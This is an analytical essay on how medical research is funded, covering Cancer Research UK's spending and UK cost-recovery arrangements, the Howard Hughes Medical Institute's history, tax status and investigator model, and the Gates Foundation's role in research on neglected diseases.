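Cancer Research UK spent £416 million on research in 2025/26, according to its latest accounts, £13 million more than the year before. The largest part, £185 million, went to projects on particular types of cancer. Another £88 million went to basic biology and £87 million to infrastructure and research relevant to all cancers. The remaining £56 million paid for administration, commercial development, research tools and other people's shares of royalties. The best available national total on a similarly broad basis is for 2019/20. In a written answer to Parliament,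 the health minister Maria Caulfield (2022), in *Cancer*, reported that the main public and charitable funders together spent £669 million on cancer research that year. Cancer Research UK's £416 million is 62% of that total, but this overstates its share because of the six years of inflation between the two figures.

### What a grant leaves out

All these shares measure what funders award, but university research costs far more. A charity grant pays direct costs such as researchers' salaries and laboratory consumables, but not energy, buildings or central administration. Donors expect their money to go straight to research, as the Institute of Cancer Research's *Create a sustainable funding model for research in universities* explains.

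In 2024/25, British charities of all kinds paid universities in England and Northern Ireland £1,175 million for research that cost £2,107 million, or 56% of the cost, according to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026). The research councils paid only 70% of the cost of the research they sponsored. These costs include an allowance for future investment, so the cash shortfall is somewhat smaller.

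At the charities' rate, a grant of £100 supports research costing £179. In England, the state covers some of the remaining £79 through the Charity Research Support Fund, which the government set up in 2006. Research England (2026), which distributes the fund, budgeted £219 million for 2025/26 and £223 million for 2026/27. According to UKRI's *QR Charity Support Fund technical guide*, Research England averages each university's charity income over four years, counting only money won in open competition. It adds up to 12% for universities in London, then divides the fund in proportion to the resulting figures.

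A university with a £100 grant receives about £18 this way and has to cover the remaining £61 itself. Some of that money comes from the state's general research grant to universities, and some comes from teaching, where fees, mainly from overseas students, produced a surplus of £3.6 billion in 2024/25.

Because the government fixes the fund's size in advance, each pound from a charity attracts less support when charities give more. Support for each £1 has fallen from 33p in 2008 to 18p, and the Institute of Cancer Research wants an extra £176 million a year to restore the earlier rate. The institute has an interest in the increase, since charities provide more than 60% of its research income and it puts its own yearly shortfall at £26 million. It recovers 57% of the cost of charity-funded research, which its staff describe as having to find 43p for every £1 a charity gives. This understates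 the gap, because 43p is the shortfall for each £1 of cost, equivalent to 75p for each £1 received. The science minister Patrick Vallance (2025), in *Charity Research Support Fund*, told Parliament that a review was assessing the fund's effectiveness.

Clinical trials need a separate arrangement because the patients are in National Health Service hospitals. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Attributing the costs of health and social care research (AcoRD)* divides the costs in England according to the purpose of each activity. For a charity's trial of a new drug against a placebo, the split is roughly as follows.

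| Who pays | What they pay for |
|---|---|
| The charity | Central coordination, assigning patients to groups at random, the placebo, tests that serve only the research question, data analysis |
| The health department, as a concession to medical research charities | Local coordination, data collection and regulatory paperwork, if existing health service staff do the work |
| The health department, for all non-commercial trials | Obtaining patients' consent, extra tests to keep them safe |
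| The health service's budget for care | The new drug, the staff who give it, ordinary follow-up |

The concession applies to members of the Association of Medical Research Charities. The Medical Research Council must pay for the same local work from its own grants, and a drug company must pay for everything beyond standard treatment.

Cancer Research UK therefore leads within a system that the state built and still largely maintains. This gives the charity more power to set the research agenda, because when it chooses a project, it also commits money from universities and hospitals. But it also depends on that support. Charities on average pay little more than half the full cost of the university research they fund. If that rate applies to Cancer Research UK, having to pay the full cost would reduce the research its budget could support to little more than half. The state could replace the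 charity's grants more easily than the charity could replace the state's laboratories and hospitals.

### The Francis Crick Institute

The state and the charities depend on each other at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory that opened in central London in 2016. The MRC, the state's research council, agreed to contribute about £300 million to setting it up, the largest share at 43% of the total. Two charities agreed to contribute another 40%, with £160 million from Cancer Research UK and £120 million from Wellcome. University College London, Imperial College London and King's College London agreed to contribute about £40 million each.

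The institute brought together scientists from the Imperial Fund's old laboratories and the MRC's National Institute for Medical Research. Cancer Research UK gave up separate control of its London laboratories for a share in a much larger one. The Crick is still the charity's biggest commitment to any one institution, with £64.8 million in grant costs recorded in 2024/25, slightly more than at the University of Cambridge. A commitment of that size gives the charity strong influence over the institute's work, but ties up money that could otherwise go to new projects elsewhere.

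### The pandemic and the loss of a coordinator

In spring 2020, lockdowns closed the charity's shops and cancelled its fundraising events. In April it cut £44 million from research funding, including money it had already promised to scientists. That summer it forecast that it would lose £300 million in income over three years and announced about 500 job cuts, roughly a quarter of its staff.

Cancer Research UK's total income was £582 million in the year to March 2021, then recovered to £668 million the following year and £719 million the year after. Shops and other trading accounted for about three-quarters of the first year's recovery, with their income rising from £48 million to £111 million. Donations and legacies were steadier, at £415 million in the worst year and £427 million in the next. By March 2026 the charity had exceeded its commitment to spend £1.5 billion on research over five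 years.

At the end of 2020 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, estimated that research charities as a whole would spend £4.1 billion less than expected by 2027. Direct research awards from charities fell by £208 million in real terms between 2018 and 2022, but Cancer Research UK accounted for only £21 million of this. Awards from some smaller charities fell far more steeply, with Blood Cancer UK's dropping from £18.4 million to £5.1 million.

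Public funders increased their awards for medical research as a whole by almost as much as charities cut theirs. But cancer research, the field where charities mattered most, still lost money. Its share of direct awards fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share for infections rose by 1.9.

The National Cancer Research Institute, which might have coordinated a response, closed soon afterwards. Funders had set it up in 2001 after the health service's first cancer plan called for formal links between them, according to Chemistry World. It had no large research budget. It worked to find gaps and prevent duplication, and ran about 20 networks in which researchers and patients planned trials together, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's National Cancer Research Institute to close* (2023).

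The institute's chair, Fiona Driscoll (2023), wrote in a letter to colleagues that it was closing because funders had taken over many of its original tasks and its board could not find a sustainable way to fund it. Cancer researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to letter from the Chair of the National Cancer Research* were mostly dismayed, though one, Emma Hall, called the decision understandable given the cuts the institute had faced.

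Driscoll's first reason is hard to reconcile with the researchers' reactions, since they would hardly have been so alarmed if funders had really taken over the work. The second is more convincing, because every funder benefits from coordination but none can raise money from the public by advertising it. Without a shared forum, the largest funder's own priorities probably have more influence.

### Whether donors favour the wrong diseases

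People donate to research on diseases they fear or have seen in their families, so public donations might draw research away from conditions that do more harm. Researchers can check this by comparing research spending with disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years. These add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by its severity.

About a quarter of direct spending is not linked to a particular disease, and the comparison depends on whether that spending is included. The table gives the 2022 figures with and without it, alongside British disease burden for 2019.

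| Disease group | Share of all direct spending | Share of spending tied to a disease | Share of burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16.8% | 23% | 17.6% |
| Infections | 15.4% | 21% | 4.0% |
| Heart, blood and stroke | 7.5% | 10% | 13.1% |
| Respiratory | 2.5% | 3% | 6.7% |

The second column is the fairer test, because measuring against all spending makes nearly every disease look underfunded. In the second column, cancer receives about 1.3 times its share of the burden. Measured against all spending, it receives almost exactly its share. Infections exceed their share by much more, but donors are not the main reason. Public funders put large sums into Covid-19, and British research on infections also serves countries where they kill far more people.

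The objection is stronger when charities and public funders are considered separately. Charities spent about 32% of their direct awards on cancer, nearly twice its share of the disease burden, while public funders spent about 8%. Donors favour cancer, and public funding offsets most of the imbalance. The totals do not show whether ministers and research councils spend less on cancer because Cancer Research UK exists, or would neglect it anyway. The offsetting seems haphazard, because charities also provide 64% of direct funding for heart disease, yet its funding remains below its share of the burden.

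Funding may be similarly biased among cancers. A study in *The Lancet Oncology*, summarised by University Hospital Southampton, covered £19.7 billion of public and charitable cancer funding worldwide from 2016 to 2020. Breast and blood cancers received the most, and lung cancer was among the least funded, although it kills more people than any other cancer.

A large general charity can correct for this better than many small ones, because people who donate to cancer research in general let its scientific committees decide which cancers to study. Cancer Research UK has supported LungVax, a vaccine intended to prevent lung cancer. It also campaigned for a law, passed in April 2026, that will ban tobacco sales to anyone born since the start of 2009 and may prevent more lung cancer than any research grant.

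Disease burden is also an imperfect guide to where research money should go. Some conditions do great harm but offer scientists few promising leads, and basic biology often helps patients with diseases it wasn't meant to address. This is a good defence of the £88 million that Cancer Research UK spends on fundamental biology, but a much weaker defence of the small sums for respiratory disease, where nobody has shown that promising leads are scarce.

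## The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and its investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) pays for basic biomedical research in the United States, mostly by employing leading scientists who stay in their own university laboratories. Unlike Cancer Research UK, it generally refuses donations. It funds its work from investments and had net assets of $27.6 billion in August 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). Its fortune began with the gift of a defence company, and a tax dispute over that gift, which ran on and off from 1955 to 1987, did much to shape the institute's present form.

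### The gift of Hughes Aircraft

Howard Hughes inherited control of a company that made oil-drilling bits and used the money to produce films and build aircraft. According to Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, he wrote a will in 1925, at about twenty, that called for a medical research institute. He took no firm steps towards creating one until the early 1950s. By 1953, an institute could also solve a business problem. Brinkley reported in *The Richest Foundation* (1986) that Hughes would neither make decisions at Hughes Tool, an important military supplier, nor let his managers make them. The secretary of the Air Force threatened to cancel the company's contracts and gave him 90 days to put things right. On the ninetieth day, 17 December 1953, Hughes turned the aircraft division into a separate company, gave all its shares to a new medical institute and made himself the institute's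 sole trustee.

The Air Force accepted the arrangement, which gave Hughes millions of dollars in tax deductions but did very little for medicine. The institute began $18 million in debt, and for ten years most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes through Hughes Tool. It spent less than $45,000 on research in 1954 and less than $5 million in total by the end of 1963.

In 1955 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, refused to treat the institute as a charity and called it "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". It reversed this decision in 1957, less than three months after Hughes lent $205,000, interest-free, to Donald Nixon, the vice-president's brother. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that the loan influenced the decision. However, the institute's spending over the next few years fits the IRS's first opinion much better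 than its second.

### The 1969 law and the exception for medical research

Other rich Americans had put companies into foundations that gave away little, and Congress acted against the practice in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The law distinguished private foundations, which usually have a single donor, from public charities, and put strict rules on the foundations, including a minimum amount they had to pay out each year. At first the minimum was the larger of their net income and a set percentage of their investments. In 1981 Congress simplified it to 5% of investment assets.

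The law also limited how much of a business a foundation could own. A private foundation and its insiders (its main donors, its managers and their families) may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares, or 35% if outsiders control the company. A foundation that receives a larger stake as a gift normally has five years to sell the excess, and faces heavy penalty taxes if it doesn't. Congress gave more time to foundations that already owned companies in 1969. In 2018 it added an exception for a foundation that owns all of a business, did not buy it and receives all its profits, as long as the donor's family does not run the business.

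HHMI owned all of Hughes Aircraft, so as a private foundation it would have had to sell at least four-fifths of the company. It avoided this by claiming to be a medical research organization, a charity that carries out medical research itself together with a hospital.

| | Private foundation | Medical research organization |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly spending | 5% of investment assets; grants count | 3.5% of endowment, on its own medical research; grants don't count |
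| Owning companies | Usually up to 20% of voting shares, including insiders' shares | No such limit |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39% | None |
| Business with insiders | Nearly all forbidden | Allowed on fair terms |

The treatment of grants matters most for how HHMI works. HHMI's *2011 Annual Report* (2011) explains that only direct research and its overheads count towards the 3.5%. Sending a university $1 million for a biologist's project would be a grant and so would not count, but HHMI is doing research itself if it hires the biologist, pays the university for the laboratory space and buys the equipment.

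This arrangement predates the law. Wernick traces it to Alan Gregg of the Rockefeller Foundation, who urged Hughes to work through university medical schools, and Hughes was already paying the salaries of six research fellows in 1951. George Thorn, a Harvard doctor who ran the institute part-time, remembered Hughes wanting only a big building with scientists in it, surrounded by a golf course. But after 1969, HHMI could not easily have stopped employing scientists and become an ordinary grant-maker.

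### The sale and the 1987 settlement

Hughes died in 1976 without a valid will or a named successor as trustee, and whoever gained control of the institute would also control Hughes Aircraft. The question of who would succeed him went to a court in Delaware, where he had incorporated both. In January 1984 the judge let the state's attorney general pick four new trustees and the institute another four, and those eight would choose a ninth. The new board made Donald Fredrickson, a former director of NIH, the first full-time president.

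In June 1985 the institute's trustees agreed to sell Hughes Aircraft to General Motors, which outbid Ford and Boeing with about $5.2 billion in cash and special shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). The sale made the institute richer than the Ford Foundation, which had $3.5 billion and had until then been the richest foundation in the country.

Brinkley writes that pressure from the IRS left the institute little choice but to sell. The status it claimed allowed it to keep the company, but the 3.5% rule made doing so awkward. The company was an unlisted defence contractor, so nobody could say what 3.5% of its value was. At the price General Motors paid, it was $182 million a year. HHMI had spent $56 million in 1983, after three years of rapid increases that its officers hoped would impress the Delaware judge. Even if the company had been worth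 only half as much in 1983, the institute's spending would have fallen well short of 3.5%.

The sale settled the endowment's value but left disputes about the past unresolved. The IRS was auditing the institute's books from 1971 to 1984. It disputed whether HHMI was a private foundation and whether research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology, which had no hospitals, counted towards the 3.5%. In *Donald Fredrickson*, an interview with The Scientist, Fredrickson insisted that HHMI was not a private foundation and did not want to be one, but asked for a clear definition of what a medical research organization could do.

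The two sides settled in 1987. HHMI kept its status in return for paying the government $35 million, less than 1% of its assets, and promising to spend $500 million over the next ten years on top of the yearly 3.5%. These terms come from Wernick's history, written more than a decade later, but they fit the institute's budget well. Adding $50 million a year to the $182 million from the 3.5% requirement gives $232 million, and HHMI's operating budget for 1988 was $230 million. That was about 4.5% of the endowment, so for ten years HHMI had to spend nearly as much as a private foundation of the same size.

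In April 1987 The Scientist reported that the ruling would let HHMI support more scientists. (The article gives the institute's assets as $45.2 billion, an obvious misprint for $5.2 billion.) The settlement also freed HHMI to spend money outside its laboratories, and it began a programme of science education grants that gave American universities and colleges more than $425 million between 1988 and 1999.

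### How the investigator model works

HHMI calls the scientists it employs investigators. They keep their professorships and laboratories, but HHMI pays their full salary, benefits, and research budget, and they can also request expensive equipment. HHMI pays the university for the space they use. An appointment lasts seven years, and the institute can renew it any number of times.

HHMI reviewers judge a scientist's record and promise rather than a list of experiments, and HHMI does not tell investigators what to study. By contrast, an applicant for an ordinary NIH project grant proposes a few years of work, reviewers score the proposal, and the scientist has to compete again when the money runs out. HHMI let Eric Kandel, who studied memory in sea snails at Columbia University, take more of a chance. He told Brinkley that with NIH money he would have worried about losing support if he had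 no results within a year or two.

If HHMI does not renew an investigator's seven-year term, it pays for two more years while the investigator looks for other money. An investigator who tries something difficult therefore has nine years before a failure could close the laboratory.

HHMI appoints few of the scientists who apply. In 2015, 894 applied, and HHMI heard research talks from 59 of them and appointed 26, according to Fleischman's *Our People*. The funding has grown since then. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* reported the change from five-year to seven-year terms in 2018. Tenn's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced* covers the 2021 round, and GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work* gives the figures for 2024.

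| Round | New investigators | Cost of each | Term | Cost of each per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26 | $5.9m | 5 years | $1.2m |
| 2018 | 19 | about $8m | 7 years | $1.1m |
| 2021 | 33 | about $9m | 7 years | $1.3m |
| 2024 | 26 | about $11m | 7 years | $1.6m |

The yearly cost per investigator rose by about a third between 2015 and 2024, roughly in line with American consumer prices, so new investigators have gained time more than money. The number of investigators grew from 130 in 1988 to 330 by the late 1990s. Philanthropy Roundtable counted about 350 in 2014, but by 2024 there were only a little over 250. If each cost $1.6 million a year, together they would account for about $400 million, less than half of what HHMI spends on medical research. Much of the rest goes to Janelia, HHMI's research campus in Virginia, and to the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, earlier-career scientists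 whose five-year terms can be renewed once.

HHMI has committed most of its money for years ahead, so it has little left to redirect. The 26 appointments it made in 2024 cost about $43 million a year, around 5% of its research spending. But it has committed the money to people, who can switch from one problem to another without asking permission. HHMI chooses these scientists, about 250 in all, and leaves most decisions about what to study to them.

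### Whether investigators do better science

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence on the model. It follows 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in its 1993, 1994 and 1995 competitions and compares them with 393 scientists who had won competitive early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, and then worked under the usual system of NIH grants. The economists chose award winners because a comparison with NIH-funded scientists in general would have shown only that HHMI appoints successful people.

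The two groups still differed, so the economists adjusted for this in two steps. First they estimated how likely HHMI would have been to appoint each scientist, given facts such as field, career stage, earlier publications and earlier grants, and gave more weight to comparison scientists who looked like probable appointees. Then they compared changes in output instead of levels:

effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

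If one scientist is simply more productive than another throughout, the difference appears both before and after the appointment, and the subtraction removes it.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | +96% |
| Flops | +35% |

A flop here is a paper that was cited less, allowing for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Investigators also changed direction more. The keywords of their papers were newer and differed more from those of their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

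Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that investigators took more risks. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, they argue, those scientists would have had more successes without more failures. The extra flops are weaker evidence than they appear, because investigators published more papers of every kind. On these estimates, a scientist who would otherwise have written 100 papers, ten of them flops, would write 139 as an investigator, 13 or 14 of them flops, so the share of flops would still be about one in ten. The share of papers that were great successes, however, rose by about 40%. The keywords are better evidence of exploration, since publishing more does not by itself make a scientist's subject newer.

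The main worry about the 96% estimate is selection. HHMI's reviewers hear candidates talk, read confidential letters and know about unpublished results, none of which appears in a database of past papers and grants. If reviewers can spot people who are about to make a discovery, output would jump after the appointment even if the money did nothing, and subtracting earlier output would not correct for this. Comparing investigators with candidates who narrowly missed appointment would be more convincing. An even better test would be for HHMI to fill its last few places by lottery among the finalists and follow the winners and losers for ten years, which would cost it very little.

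Even if the whole effect is real, the study cannot show what caused it. Investigators got more freedom and longer support, but also more money and a title that may attract better students and more citations. Congress could copy the long terms without paying for the large budgets, but whether that would work depends on how much of the effect came from the long terms. A method that suits 73 exceptional scientists also may not suit the tens of thousands whom NIH supports, most of whom were not chosen as likely to succeed with a free hand. The study makes it likely that HHMI's way of funding helps very good scientists do more important work, but the increase is probably well below a doubling.

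### A small share of the money

HHMI spent $1.05 billion in the year to August 2025, including $846.5 million on medical research. NIH's total for fiscal 2025 was $47.0 billion, more than fifty times HHMI's medical research spending. HHMI funds nearly all basic research, which receives about half of NIH's money, and HHMI's research spending is under 4% of that half.

The share used to be larger. Physics Today put NIH's budget for fiscal 1987 at around $6 billion, and HHMI's $230 million the following year was nearly 4% of that. HHMI's endowment has since grown fivefold, from $5.2 billion to $27.6 billion, but NIH's budget has grown nearly eightfold. HHMI's payout rate has also fallen, from 5.6% in 2011, when it disbursed $905 million from an endowment of $16.1 billion, to 3.8% in 2024/25. After inflation, it spent about a fifth less in 2024/25 than in 2011, though the two reports may count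 spending slightly differently.

HHMI leads in choosing people. More than 30 current or former investigators have won Nobel Prizes, a large number for an organization that has never employed more than a few hundred at a time. Some had done the prize-winning work before HHMI hired them. Thomas Cech, for example, joined in 1988 and shared the 1989 chemistry prize for discoveries about RNA that he had made earlier in the decade. The prizes are therefore better evidence of HHMI's judgement than of its effect, but that judgement is itself influential because universities and students treat an HHMI appointment as a sign that a scientist is worth backing.

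HHMI also entered some fields early. It made neuroscience its fourth main subject in about 1983. Three years later James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, told Brinkley that the neurosciences were ready for explosive growth but that NIH was unlikely to put much more money into them. In the mid-1980s HHMI took up structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, and paid $3.2 million for an X-ray beam at Brookhaven National Laboratory. This gave it a good deal of influence for the price, because researchers across the field could use the equipment. In 1986 it helped organise international meetings on mapping the human genome. The Department of Energy was already planning a genome project, so Wernick is too generous in saying that HHMI's efforts led to the Human Genome Project.

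Scientists worried early on about how this would affect NIH. The Scientist's *Letters* recounts that Sandra Panem, writing in *The Scientist* in 1987, feared that the best researchers would join HHMI, advise it on appointments and lose their loyalty to NIH. At Yale, the dean of the medical school called HHMI's laboratory an "island of luxury" among run-down university ones, and some staff thought HHMI's scientists were less able than Yale's. This was before Fredrickson replaced personal recommendations with proper searches.

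No large university depends on HHMI today. New York University and the University of Chicago had three investigators each in December 2024, according to The Transmitter's *HHMI investigators* (2024). NIH has adopted something like HHMI's approach in a few small programmes. Its Pioneer Award, which began in 2004, gives a scientist five years of support based on the person and a bold idea, without a detailed plan. The close resemblance suggests that HHMI's example influenced NIH, but NIH still spends most of its money on projects.

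HHMI has acted most independently in publishing. Since 1 January 2026, its scientists have had to post their main papers publicly as preprints, before a journal accepts them, and to post revised versions too. JMU Libraries' *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI)* notes that the papers must carry a licence that lets anyone reuse them. NIH dropped its twelve-month delay on free access in July 2025, but its rule covers papers that a journal has accepted. Under HHMI's rule, journals no longer control when other scientists can read a result.

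### Federal cuts in 2025 and 2026

From early 2025 the Trump administration disrupted NIH's grants, and scientists lost jobs and laboratories. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports that the disruption was much deeper than NIH's nearly unchanged total budget would suggest. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to cut NIH by more than 12%. Ninety-five scientific societies and patient groups signed a letter opposing the request, according to Bergstrom (2026), in *AGU Joins Letter from Research Community Opposing Cuts to NIH*.

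A 12% cut would be about $5.6 billion a year, more than five times what HHMI spends. If HHMI gave up its plan to last forever and used its whole endowment to fill the gap, the endowment would run out in about five years.

HHMI's spending on medical research rose by $40 million, or 5%, in the year to August 2025, while its investments returned $3.1 billion. Lack of cash did not prevent a larger increase, because HHMI could have raised $11.5 billion within a year. Its investigator competitions of 2018, 2021 and 2024 were three years apart, but in May 2026 HHMI stated on its website only that the next would open "within 5 years". It has also funded new work, including projects that apply AI to biology. Eric Gouaux and Michael Rosen, for example, are using AI to interpret microscope images of molecules inside cells.

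HHMI's spending on education, fellowships and media fell by 40%, from $109.9 million to $66.1 million. In February 2025 it had abruptly ended Inclusive Excellence, a $60 million programme that helped universities teach science to students from a wider range of backgrounds. The administration was then attacking diversity programmes, and Inside Philanthropy's *Is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute Turning Away from DEI for Good* asked whether the retreat was permanent. HHMI's endowment means it doesn't need federal grants, but the government can still put pressure on it through its tax status and through the universities where its investigators work, which do need them.

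HHMI still benefits greatly from the medical research organization status it kept in 1987. A private foundation with HHMI's recent net assets of $25.6 billion would have had to pay out about $1.3 billion in a year, roughly $230 million more than HHMI spent, and would have owed around $27 million in tax on its investment income. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to raise that tax from 1.39% to 10% for the largest private foundations. The Senate dropped the increase, which would not have applied to HHMI anyway.

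## The Gates Foundation and research on neglected diseases

The Gates Foundation is an ordinary private foundation under American tax law, so unlike HHMI, it is subject to the 5% payout rule. Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, and Melinda French Gates set it up in 2000, and the investor Warren Buffett has given it tens of billions of dollars since 2006. Much of its research money goes to neglected diseases, which occur mostly in poor countries and whose patients cannot pay enough to attract commercial drug development.

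The Gates Foundation entered a field that was already mature. Malaria and tuberculosis research had journals, specialist institutes and government money for most of the twentieth century. The foundation has never paid for most of the work. In 2023 it provided less than a fifth of the world's funding for neglected disease research, and the US government gave two and a half times as much. But the foundation gave more than all the other governments combined, and in some parts of the field it decides which research is done next.

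### Why a patent is worth little

A patent gives a drug's inventor the sole right to sell it for a number of years. The value of that right depends on what patients, or those who pay for them, can afford:

yearly profit = number of patients × (price − cost of making and supplying the drug).

Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop, including the failures along the way, and 40,000 people a year need it. To recover its money in ten years, a company has to earn $500 more from each patient than it spends on making the drug. Health services in rich countries routinely pay such prices. If the patients are farmers who can pay only $5 above cost, the company earns $200,000 a year and would need a thousand years to recover its money, so a longer patent would hardly help.

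This is a market failure, meaning that private buyers and sellers produce less of something than its benefits justify. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) estimates that each dollar invested in global health research returns $405 in benefits to society. PATH is a nonprofit that develops such products, so it stands to gain from a high estimate. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the research would be worth about four times its cost, and a company could capture almost none of that value.

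Sleeping sickness shows how badly patients can fare when a drug is unprofitable. Tsetse flies spread this parasitic disease, which is almost always fatal without treatment. In the late 1990s doctors still relied on melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. Eflornithine was safer, but it made no money, and its producer stopped making it in 1995 (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). Production resumed in 2001, after campaigners had shamed the industry and another company had found a market for the same compound in a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair.

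Governments fund much research that has no market, but most people with neglected diseases live in countries that have had little money, and richer countries have few of the patients. Low- and middle-income governments spent $113 million on neglected disease research in 2023, of which India provided $89 million. PATH counts about $133 million from South Africa over ten years, mostly from two public institutions.

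Dengue, a mosquito-borne virus, is close to a test of this explanation because some of its new patients can pay. It has spread into several high-income countries, and a commercial market for dengue vaccines has appeared. Companies have also put more money into dengue drugs. According to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), companies spent $152 million on dengue from 2021 to 2023, more than in the twelve years from 2007 to 2018. NIH was the largest funder of dengue research every year until 2022, but its spending has fallen by 69% since 2016, and in 2023 it spent less than a third as much as companies did. Companies overtook NIH once dengue had a commercial market, which matters for any comparison with AI safety because its most likely buyers are rich.

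### How product development partnerships work

A product development partnership is a nonprofit that runs drug and vaccine projects with companies and universities. Donors and scientists founded about a dozen around 2000. Each partnership raises money from foundations and governments, picks promising compounds, pays for the laboratory work and trials, and drops the compounds that fail. Companies contribute compounds, chemists or factories, and usually agree to supply the finished product cheaply in poor countries while keeping the right to sell it elsewhere. Because donors have already paid for development, the price has to cover only manufacture and supply.

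The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) is one of these partnerships. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières founded it in 2003 with public research bodies from several countries. Sleeping sickness was one of the first diseases it worked on, and the Gates Foundation and European governments helped pay for the work. DNDi first tested a combination of eflornithine and an older drug. From 2009, this combination cut the infusions a patient needed from 56 to 14. DNDi then revived fexinidazole, a compound that a German company had abandoned in the 1980s. It worked with the drug company Sanofi to turn the compound into a ten-day course of pills, which regulators cleared in 2018.

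Both treatments still required a lot of supervision, which is hard to provide in remote villages. In 2009 DNDi's scientists chose another compound, acoziborole, from a family of boron molecules that an American biotechnology company had been studying. They tested a single dose on 208 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea. About 95% of those with advanced disease were free of it 18 months later. The trial had no comparison group, partly because too few patients remained for one. The result is still convincing because untreated patients almost never recover. Congo registered acoziborole in June 2026, and Sanofi supplies its sleeping sickness drugs free through the World Health Organization (WHO).

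Reported cases of sleeping sickness fell from nearly 40,000 in 1998 to fewer than 1,000 a year from 2018. Screening teams and tsetse traps were responsible for much of the decline, most of which came before fexinidazole. The partnership added a series of increasingly safe and simple treatments, which no company would have developed for profit as the disease became rarer and the market shrank further.

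The partnerships look cheap partly because their accounts leave out the compounds and staff time that companies provide for free. Anderson reports that Veronika von Messling, a senior official in Germany's research ministry, called them "an amazingly good deal" at the World Health Summit in Berlin in 2026.

### G-FINDER and what it counts

Most of what is known about who funds research on neglected diseases comes from G-FINDER, a yearly survey whose figures begin in 2007. Impact Global Health, a think tank in Sydney, sends the survey to more than 900 funders, research institutes and companies in about 60 countries, according to *Introduction to the G-FINDER project*, which it published under its former name, Policy Cures Research.

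Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2023) sets out three tests for including a disease. The disease must disproportionately affect people in low- and middle-income countries, patients must need a new or better product, and the commercial market must be too small to attract companies. The report applies these tests to each type of product, so it includes dengue drugs but not dengue vaccines. It counts spending on basic research, development and trials, but not the cost of delivering treatments, health systems research, gifts in kind, or money promised but not yet paid.

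These rules affect the shares. The market test excludes the research that companies most want to do, which is part of the reason industry's share is low. Excluding delivery leaves out most of the Gates Foundation's global health spending, including its large grants for vaccination. WHO's *R&D funding flows for neglected diseases (G-FINDER)* also warns that the totals are underestimates because some funders don't reply.

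The Gates Foundation pays for G-FINDER, the survey that provides the main evidence of how much the field depends on the foundation. This is a potential conflict of interest, but the survey's analysts have openly criticized that dependence. TB Online's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns* reproduces their conclusion, from the edition covering 2016, that the world "can ill afford" to keep relying on the US government and the Gates Foundation for two-thirds of the funding. The greater risk is probably that the foundation could stop paying for the survey, leaving nobody with comparable figures.

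The first survey found about $2.5 billion in research spending for 2007, at the prices of the time, about 18% of it from the Gates Foundation. Spending rose by $443.7 million between 2007 and 2011, according to DNDi's *G-FINDER Report 2012* (2012). The table continues the series at 2022 prices. The later totals cover slightly more diseases than the earlier ones.

| Year | Total | Share from philanthropy |
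|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $3,734m | 22% |
| 2014 | $3,723m | 21% |
| 2015 | $3,664m | 21% |
| 2016 | $3,940m | 21% |
| 2017 | $4,169m | 20% |
| 2018 | $4,609m | 18% |
| 2019 | $4,553m | 19% |
| 2020 | $4,375m | 20% |
| 2021 | $4,377m | 19% |
| 2022 | $3,931m | 20% |

Inflation explains about 71% of the drop in 2022. In cash terms, funders spent only 3% less than the year before.

Funding for research on neglected diseases totaled $4.17 billion in 2023, slightly less than in 2022 after adjusting for inflation. Governments gave $2.622 billion, or 63%, their lowest share on record. The NIH alone gave $1.827 billion, or 44% of the total. Philanthropic funders gave $929 million (22%) and companies gave $619 million (15%). The Gates Foundation provided $775 million, which was 83% of the philanthropic money and just under 19% of the total. According to PATH, funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024,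 the third annual decline in a row.

Philanthropy has consistently supplied around a fifth of the money, and the Gates Foundation's own share was almost the same in 2023 as in 2007. The US government dominates the field by budget share. Unlike in molecular biology after the war, the private share did not collapse as public spending grew. NIH and the foundation both increased their spending during the 2010s, and public spending has been shrinking since 2019.

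### Where the foundation's share is larger

The foundation's share varies with how much the disease matters to rich countries. The table gives the shares of 2022 spending on the four best-funded diseases or disease groups.

| Disease | NIH | Gates Foundation | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 70% | 8.5% | 15% |
| Tuberculosis | 42% | 22% | 14% |
| Malaria | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 34% | 27% | 14% |

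Many Americans have HIV, and NIH pays for most of the research on it. Few Americans catch malaria in the United States, and the foundation gives nearly as much for malaria research as NIH does. In 2023 the foundation gave $181 million and NIH gave $201 million. Even so, the foundation was not the largest funder of research on any of the four in 2022.

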